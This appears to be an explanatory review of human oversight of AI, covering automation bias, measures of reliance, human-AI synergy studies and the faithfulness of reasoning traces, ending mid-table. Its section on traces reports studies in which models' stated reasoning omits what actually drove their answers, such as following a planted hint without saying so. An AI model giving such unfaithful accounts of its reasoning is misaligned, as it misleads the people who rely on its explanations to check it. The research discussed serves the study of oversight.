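# Human capacities for working with AI systems: following, questioning, verifying, disagreeing and keeping responsibility

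## The five capacities and why they are in question

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. With ordinary chatbots, oversight falls mostly to the user. The companies that sell chatbots warn users that the system can make mistakes and ask them to check important information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticizes these companies for giving users almost no means of checking it.

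Supervising a machine in this way takes five capacities: following how the system reached its output, questioning that output, verifying it, disagreeing with it when it is wrong, and keeping responsibility for the result. People can have any one of them without the others.

### Five questions about one diagnosis

A physician examines a dark patch on a patient's back and suspects early melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She describes the patch to an AI system, which instead suggests seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. It gives a paragraph of reasons and cites two articles. If she accepts the suggestion, the patient goes home; otherwise, she takes a biopsy (a tissue sample for the laboratory).

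| Capacity | The question it answers | What the physician would do |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Can I see how it got here? | Trace the suggestion back to the features of the patch that led to it |
| Questioning | Do I ask for reasons and notice what is missing? | Ask what speaks against a harmless growth, and notice that the answer ignores a recent change of colour |
| Verifying | Can I establish whether it is right? | Take the biopsy and wait for the laboratory |
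| Disagreeing | Will I reject it when I should? | Hold to her suspicion although the system has given reasons against it |
| Responsibility | Can I answer for the outcome? | Explain the decision to the patient, and own it if the patch turns out to be cancer |

Following concerns how an answer was reached, while verifying concerns the answer itself. Questioning may end with no answer at all, if the physician concludes that she does not know enough to name a diagnosis. Disagreeing differs from verifying because it depends on willingness rather than ability. She may have good grounds for doubt and still go along with the answer.

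A minority of physicians use AI for diagnosis, but the share is growing. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covered 1,692 US physicians early in 2026. Of those who answered the question, 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

### How the capacities come apart

A biopsy can settle the physician's case without her following the AI system's reasoning, because the pathologist examines the tissue and doesn't use that reasoning to reach a finding.

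A person can also follow an answer back to its sources and end up wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to what it finds. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician had started out right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

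The numbers are small, and supportive citations were not assigned at random, so the questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder. Still, these physicians were roughly following the usual warning-label advice. They checked whether the source backed the claim, but that check could not establish whether the claim was true of the case.

People also often understand a problem without having the power to fix it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that intervention depends on both understanding that action is needed and having the control to carry it out. Their example is a tool that scans head CT images for bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews its flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance. The clinician may understand that the tool keeps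 missing one kind of bleed and can correct its reading of a particular scan, but someone else decides whether to retrain it.

A person can be held responsible for an AI system's output without having followed, questioned, verified or disagreed with it. For example, a hospital could require a physician to sign off on every AI-suggested diagnosis, allow her a minute for each, and put her name on the chart. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious failure of oversight, because it gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", while everyone else believes that a human is in control.

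### Control rooms and cockpits

Engineers met these problems long before modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described them for chemical plants, power stations and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which most later work still builds on. She starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator mainly with watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

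Automation makes both of those jobs harder. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may have only a beginner's skill when something unusual goes wrong and he has to take over. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, and an emergency leaves no time for that. Laboratory studies of vigilance had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without paying attention to them.

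Bainbridge's sharpest argument is that verifying the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does. It uses more variables and more exact criteria, and it works faster, so he cannot check in real time whether it is applying its rules correctly. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make those decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them.

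She also saw that an operator who doubts the computer needs to go back through its steps and find where he disagrees with it. The computer therefore has to work by methods and at a speed he can follow, even when a less intelligible method would be technically better. Bainbridge reasoned from the engineering literature of her day and ran no experiment of her own, but much of the present debate about AI explanations is about whether to accept a technically worse method so that people can follow it.

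Aviation researchers then named and measured the watching problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios that included opportunities for automation-related errors, in "glass cockpits" where computer displays replace dials. They defined automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. It leads people to act on wrong prompts, which are errors of commission, as when the physician sends a patient with melanoma home because the system labels the growth harmless. It also leads them to miss problems the automation did not flag, which are errors of omission, as when she never looks at another patch on the patient's shoulder because the system did not flag it. In a related problem, automation-induced complacency, people monitor less because the system has worked well so far.

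The effect in medicine can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. The review reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The product did not exist, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to clinical practice. It is harder to explain away the larger drop among inexperienced readers, or the size of the drop among very experienced ones.

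The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often explain such lapses with dual-process theory, the idea that human thinking comes in two kinds. In the version set out in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013), Type 1 processes run autonomously and do not require working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are thinking about. Type 2 processes rely heavily on working memory and support hypothetical thinking, the ability to suppose that things are otherwise. Type 1 processes produce a default response, which Type 2 processes may or may not change. Evans and Stanovich call this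 arrangement "default-interventionist".

Many readers know the two kinds as "System 1" and "System 2". Stanovich introduced those labels in 1999, but he and Evans have since dropped them because they wrongly suggest that each kind is a single system in the brain. Critics of the whole family of theories object that the definitions are vague, that the features attributed to each type (fast and unconscious for one, slow and conscious for the other) often fail to occur together, and that one kind of process could explain the same data. Evans and Stanovich concede much of the first two points and defend only the narrower distinction about working memory and hypothetical thinking.

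Mitchell and colleagues apply the theory to AI. They argue that effective oversight needs deliberate thinking, but routine decisions invite quick thinking, and people do not switch easily between the two in the middle of a task. An AI suggestion provides a ready-made default, which is consistent with this account. Shaw and Nave's related term "cognitive surrender" describes adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

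Slowing down does not guarantee that the physician will reach the right diagnosis. Evans's list of fallacies in the popular version of dual-process theory includes the beliefs that Type 1 thinking always causes bias and that Type 2 thinking always produces the right answer. An expert's instant suspicion of melanoma may be correct, and she can then spend ten careful minutes convincing herself that the system's wrong diagnosis fits.

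### What language models change

Bainbridge's operator could compare a reading with a target value, and earlier AI tools gave people a single output to judge, such as a risk score. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generate text. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long answers or programs often have no single correct version to check against. If the physician asks for a treatment plan, several plans may be acceptable, and a bad one may differ from a good one only in a single dose or a missing question about pregnancy.

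The text also reads well whether or not it is right. Many writers assume that fluency makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Experiments do show that wrong answers from a language model mislead trained people. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For one of the two groups, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, and that group did significantly worse.

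Language models also have the advantage that they can explain in plain words why a diagnosis seems likely, whereas a CT tool gives a probability and a highlighted region. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that such explanations can help physicians understand and verify a diagnosis. They make the answer seem easier to follow, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it.

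Pilots and radiologists can check a machine's suggestion against their training. *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay Stein credits jointly to himself and three AI tools, argues that AI has spread automation bias to people who have no such standard. An office worker who asks an AI whether a contract clause is enforceable may not know what a sound answer looks like, and so may see no reason to recheck a wrong one. Stein relies more on examples than data, but the group he describes is certainly large. CTV News reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, passed one billion active users in July 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports, from the company's own usage data, that people are using ChatGPT more often over time and for a wider range of tasks.

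### The case for depending on machines

There is a serious argument that none of this is a problem in itself, because people have always relied on things outside their heads. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to change what a task demands of the mind and so reduce mental effort. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. The University of Waterloo's *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think* describes the behaviour as almost as old as the human brain. Some philosophers go further and hold that a notebook its owner reliably consults is part of the owner's mind.

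People depend on other people in the same way. The patient with the dark patch cannot check the physician, and the physician cannot check the chemistry of the laboratory's stains, yet nobody thinks either is failing. Even Stein grants that skipping the check is often efficient, since verifying an answer can take longer than generating it.

A stronger version of the argument holds that human checking may make results worse. An essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together. Results from the CORA study support this. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians, who used their judgement about when to accept its answers, were right in 82.6%, so they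 would have done better by accepting all of them. They answered correctly 31 times when CORA was wrong, but they rejected its correct advice 61 times when their own answer was wrong.

Dependence alone is not harmful. On a test like that one it would have been the better policy, though it took an answer key to show that. The physician can trust the laboratory because other people have validated its methods, keep inspecting its work and will answer for its mistakes. In much current use of AI, the institution instead relies on the user's own check as the safeguard. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that keeping a human in the loop assumes effective and consistent reviewers, but reviewers are not always effective and consistent. If they are not, nobody has properly checked the output, and the physician's name is still on the chart. When the AMA asked physicians to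 rank seven regulatory actions by how far each would increase their trust in AI tools, clear rules on liability came first.

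## How researchers measure reliance on AI

A hospital that counts on its physicians to catch an AI system's mistakes needs to know how often they do. Researchers study this as reliance, which means acting on an AI system's output. Over-reliance is accepting an incorrect output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, case by case.

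### Answer, advice, answer

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The researcher knows the correct answers and can therefore tell which advice is wrong. The CORA study of dermatology physicians worked this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this kind of design.

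*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical experiment. In it, 200 online participants each judged which of 16 hotel reviews were fake. They classified a review, saw the AI's classification, and could then change their answer. They earned 12 cents for each correct answer.

The first answer matters because agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance. If a physician already thinks a patch is harmless and the AI system classifies it as harmless, she agrees with the system but hasn't relied on it. Some researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer rather than how often they agree with it, but that count includes switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

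Asking people how much they trust an AI system also has limits as a measure of reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings of their own reliance on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Even if people could report exactly how often they follow advice, their ratings wouldn't show whether the advice was correct.

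### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues set aside every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start. For the cases where they disagreed, they defined two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

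RAIR and RSR both have to be high, because someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. Design changes often raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for instance, explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with another style of explanation, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

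Participants who judged hotel reviews without explanations had an RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and resisted its wrong advice 80% of the time. These averages are rough because the researchers had to infer switching in four of the datasets by comparing people who had advice with people who didn't.

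People in these experiments were mostly too stubborn, the opposite of automation bias. The design may contribute, since people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. The CORA physicians gave in more often. They kept 31 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted, an RSR of 65%.

### A hundred patients

Suppose the physician and the AI system each judge 100 patches as melanoma or harmless, with these results:

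| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 60 | 10 |
| Physician wrong | 25 | 5 |

Alone, the physician gets 70 right and the AI gets 85. She then sees its answers. She switches in 20 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right (RAIR 80%) and holds firm in 4 of the 10 where only she is right (RSR 40%). Her final score is:

60 + (25 × 0.80) + (10 × 0.40) = 84

That is 14 higher than her score alone, but one lower than the AI's. If she had always known whose answer to take, she would have scored 95. She would still have missed the other five because both she and the AI got them wrong.

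She switched 26 times, 20 times correctly and 6 times wrongly, and ended up agreeing with the AI on 91 patches. A colleague who switched in all 25 cases where the AI was right, and in only one where it was wrong, would also agree with it on 91 patches but would score 94. Another, who switched in 16 of the 25 cases where the AI was right and in all 10 where it was wrong, would have the same agreement rate and score 76.

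The way researchers count over-reliance also changes the result. Ten of the 22 papers in Raees and Papangelis's review used an older measure, which counts every wrong final answer the person shares with the AI. By that measure, the physician over-relied in 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. In five of those 11 cases, she had made the mistake before she saw any advice. Schemmer and colleagues' measure excludes such cases, which lowers her rate to 6 of 10, or 60%.

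To score higher than the AI, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces by changing its correct answers. She corrected four and introduced five, so she scored lower. A more accurate AI leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to get wrong. At the average rates Berger and colleagues found, she would score only 76.5.

These measures count every error as equally bad. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that detects errors from oversight that achieves synergy, where the person and the AI together outperform either alone. The physician caught four of the AI's mistakes but rejected five of its correct answers, so she falls short of synergy. But if the four mistakes were missed melanomas, and the five rejections led only to unnecessary biopsies, her patients were better off with her than with the AI alone.

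### Sensitivity and criterion

A physician who accepts more advice will accept more of the correct advice and more of the wrong advice. To separate this general readiness from the ability to tell good advice from bad, researchers borrow signal detection theory from the psychology of perception. It starts from two rates, which Berger and colleagues calculate over the cases of disagreement. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice the person accepts, the same as RAIR. The false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice the person accepts, or 1 − RSR. The formulas are:

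d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 for someone who accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice, and rises as the person gets better at telling the two apart. The criterion, c, is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it.

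The physician accepts 80% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25, her d′ is 0.59 and her c is −0.55. She accepts advice readily and is poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The table shows how her score changes if only d′ or only c changes.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
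| As she is | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 84.0 |
| More sceptical | 62% | 38% | 0.59 | 0 | 81.5 |
| Best criterion for her sensitivity | 97% | 90% | 0.59 | −1.56 | 85.2 |
| Twice the sensitivity | 87% | 48% | 1.18 | −0.55 | 87.0 |

A warning that made her more sceptical would cut her over-reliance by more than a third, but it would also lower her score, because she would reject more correct advice. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success. At her present sensitivity, no criterion would put her score more than a fraction of a point above the AI's 85, so to improve further she would need to get better at recognising its mistakes.

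An intervention can change people's criterion (how readily they follow AI advice) without changing their sensitivity (how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the explanations had much the same effect on how often people followed correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against concluding that they improved sensitivity.

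In their ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people both discriminated poorly and accepted too little. The average rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6.

Both measures become unstable when a test contains few errors. A reviewer who accepts none of four wrong outputs has a false-alarm rate of 0, which makes d′ infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so 0 out of 4 becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. The paper also advises estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

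### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known meta-analysis of this research. It statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

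People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with that better performer, the combination did worse on tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and slightly better on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the gain was not statistically significant.

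The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study that used the same design for several tasks. People scored 81% at classifying birds and the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI scored 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

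The 2024 result is now dated in that few of those experiments used a modern language model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss had already disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the result might not last.

But the earlier finding has largely held up. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a successor to the earlier analysis, restricted to generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and update the results. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Humans checked only a small sample of the agents' work, and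 the studies vary enormously. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it also lags behind the models people now use.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a study of people in conversation with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People worked alone first and then in dialogue with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71% and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16. These gains are measured against the person alone, which is an easier test than Vaccaro's. But people with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone,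 so they cannot simply have copied its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment in which people saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. This suggests that experiments with one-way advice are a poor guide to what people can do in a conversation, but it doesn't prove that dialogue made the difference, because the tasks also differed.

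### What laboratory tasks leave out

Researchers include many AI errors in their experiments so that they can study how people respond to them. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half its verdicts on them were wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, also made half the AI's answers wrong. They reason that with a nearly perfect AI, people who trusted every answer would appear to be judging well.

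People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, and they missed a smaller share as the proportion rose. If the same is true of AI errors, people will catch a smaller share of them at work, where one answer in fifty may be wrong, than in a laboratory experiment where half are wrong.

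A high error rate also makes it unclear what participants should have done. The hotel-review participants got 55.5% right on their own, and the AI got 50% right on the reviews they saw. Keeping their own answers was reasonable overall, even though every refusal of correct advice counted as under-reliance. The participants had no figures on the AI's accuracy.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) that researchers can call a decision biased only if an ideally rational person could have worked out the right one from the same information, including how the answers would be scored. They found 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to show flaws in people's judgement, but only 10 had given participants enough information to support the claim. By their standard, a physician who biopsies tissue that turns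 out to be benign may still have made a good decision.

Participants usually have no experience with the task, and little depends on their answers. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and in seven papers the researchers simulated the AI. Palod and colleagues paid participants 25 cents for a correct judgement. People put more effort into checking when a mistake would have consequences for them, so low stakes may exaggerate over-reliance. High error rates may hide it, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

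Most experiments also end before people can learn when the AI fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether people's answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When the AI explained its answers, people working with it tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone if they got feedback (g = 0.30, though the estimate is uncertain), and did worse than the better of the two if they didn't (g = −0.31). None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

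## Following an AI system's reasoning

The physician can learn from an explanation only if she can follow it, and what she follows depends on what the system shows her. Suppose she asks a reasoning model her question. This kind of language model generates a long stretch of text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. She might see the raw trace, a summary of it written by another model, or a post-hoc explanation, which a model generates after the answer to justify it.

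People who use the best-known chatbots rarely see a raw trace. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excludes GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from its comparison because the companies release only summaries of those models' traces. Most research on traces therefore uses open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and run.

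### Legible and faithful

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow a trace or explanation, and faithfulness is whether it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation was easy to follow, but it left out the lookup table.

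Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace. Their running example is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The hypotenuse is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm.

- Causal relevance: changing a step would change the answer. If the model would answer 30 whatever the trace gave as the hypotenuse, that step did no work.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the steps. If someone plants the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" in the question and the model copies 32, the steps about the hypotenuse are not the real reason for its answer.
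- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps follow the rules of correct reasoning.

They are inconsistent about whether reasoning must be sound. They say soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly and its trace can record that accurately, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The first position makes more sense here, because a physician looking for a system's mistake needs a trace that contains the mistake.

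An unfaithful trace may still be useful, depending on how it is unfaithful. If a planted answer drove the result and the trace gives other reasons, Barez and colleagues call it actively misleading. If the trace contains an error that the model corrected without mention, the answer may be right even though the written steps are wrong. A trace that omits a shortcut, as in the sum above, is incomplete but not false.

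Researchers usually look for omissions by planting a misleading hint in a question. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, did this with 12 open-weight models and multiple-choice questions. The hints included a professor's stated preference for one option and an answer presented as leaked. In 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint, Young searched the reasoning trace and the visible answer for words tied to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". The words appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

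Searching for keywords is crude because a trace can mention the professor without attributing the answer to him. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion study of the same models, used language models as judges instead and found that traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A 2025 study had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The results also depend on how the traces are judged, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

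DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, 89.9%. However, in 92.5% of the cases where it followed a hint, the keywords appeared in its trace but not in its visible answer. If the physician had mentioned that a colleague thought the patch was harmless, and that remark had determined the model's answer, she might find the remark in the trace but not in the answer. Young didn't test summaries, which could also omit the remark.

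The physician can test an explanation by changing the input, without looking inside the model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by whether they predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses, giving its range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When an AI agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused it. If the explanation for the physician's patch relies on its even border, she can resubmit the description with a ragged border and see whether the diagnosis changes. Answers vary from one run to the next, so Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version, which few physicians will do.

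Whether faithfulness matters depends on the question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) distinguishes whether an answer is correct from whether the trace validly derives it. A valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it, so a mathematician can ignore faithfulness. A description of a patch doesn't establish a diagnosis in that way, so the physician needs to know which features the suggestion rests on. If the trace lists the wrong features, she will check those instead.

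### Five explanations, eight exam problems

Palod and colleagues tested whether these texts help people who cannot check the answer. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and put 25 in each of five groups. Everyone judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the question and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the raw trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation giving arguments for and against it.

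The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The published figures point to a different conclusion about the traces. In the table below, "false trust" is Palod and colleagues' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The share of wrong answers detected is 100% minus the share accepted. The last two columns, calculated from the acceptance rates, show d′, which measures how well people told correct answers from wrong ones, and c, which is lower the more readily they accepted any answer.

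| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers detected | Accuracy | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
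| Raw trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

The paper says that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the bare answer, but in its own table the bare answer has the highest false trust. People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers when they saw a trace and 54.2% when they saw only the answer. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0% with a trace. If traces had merely been persuasive, acceptance of wrong answers would have risen as well.

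Traces and two-sided explanations gave the same accuracy and nearly the same d′, which measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. They seem to differ mainly in c, the readiness to accept an answer. Both improved d′ compared with seeing only the answer. Two-sided explanations left people about as ready to accept, but traces made them readier, so people with a trace caught no more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

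The choice between the two then depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Where a missed error could be a missed melanoma, two-sided explanations have the advantage, with 53% of wrong answers detected against 46%. Where the AI is nearly always right, readiness to accept helps. If 90% of its answers were correct and people kept accepting at the same rates, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. (Someone who accepted everything would score 90%.)

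The one-sided explanation fits the paper's warning better. It raised acceptance of correct answers almost as much as the trace did, but people who saw it caught only 42% of the wrong answers, the fewest of any group. Chatbots give this kind of explanation when someone asks them to justify an answer.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point gap in detection between traces and two-sided explanations is about one standard error. Judgements by the same person also tend to be similar, which makes the uncertainty larger still, and the main text reports no significance tests. The figures can't establish that traces are as good as two-sided explanations, but they also don't support the claim that only two-sided explanations help. The best groups scored 60.4% on a task where guessing scores 50%.

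The results also varied with how well people knew the problem, though these subgroups are even smaller. People who thought they could solve it given time were most accurate with two-sided explanations (64.0%). Those who said they couldn't solve it were slightly more accurate with traces than with two-sided explanations (58.9% against 56.7%), and traces also led to the lowest false trust in this group. People who already knew the answer were most accurate with no explanation (80.0%).

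The more worrying finding about traces is that people who felt a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer tended to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. People said they got this help from 56.5% of traces and 83.0% of one-sided explanations, although a different model had written the one-sided explanations after the fact. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and the published rates imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers in those cases. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only about 22% of the wrong answers. Feeling helped may not have caused them to accept the answer, because they rated the text after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer has little reason to call its reasoning helpful.

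### Finding the faulty step

Palod and colleagues asked only whether the answer was right. A reader who follows the reasoning should also be able to say where it goes wrong. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this ability in 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. The study distinguished the trace from its representation, the form in which a reader sees it, and compared six representations.

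GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering in all six formats. The researchers kept only the problems it got right every time and inserted a single wrong calculation or false premise into some of the reasoning traces. Participants had to pick the faulty step or say that there was none. A false alarm was a report of an error in a sound trace.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located |
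|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
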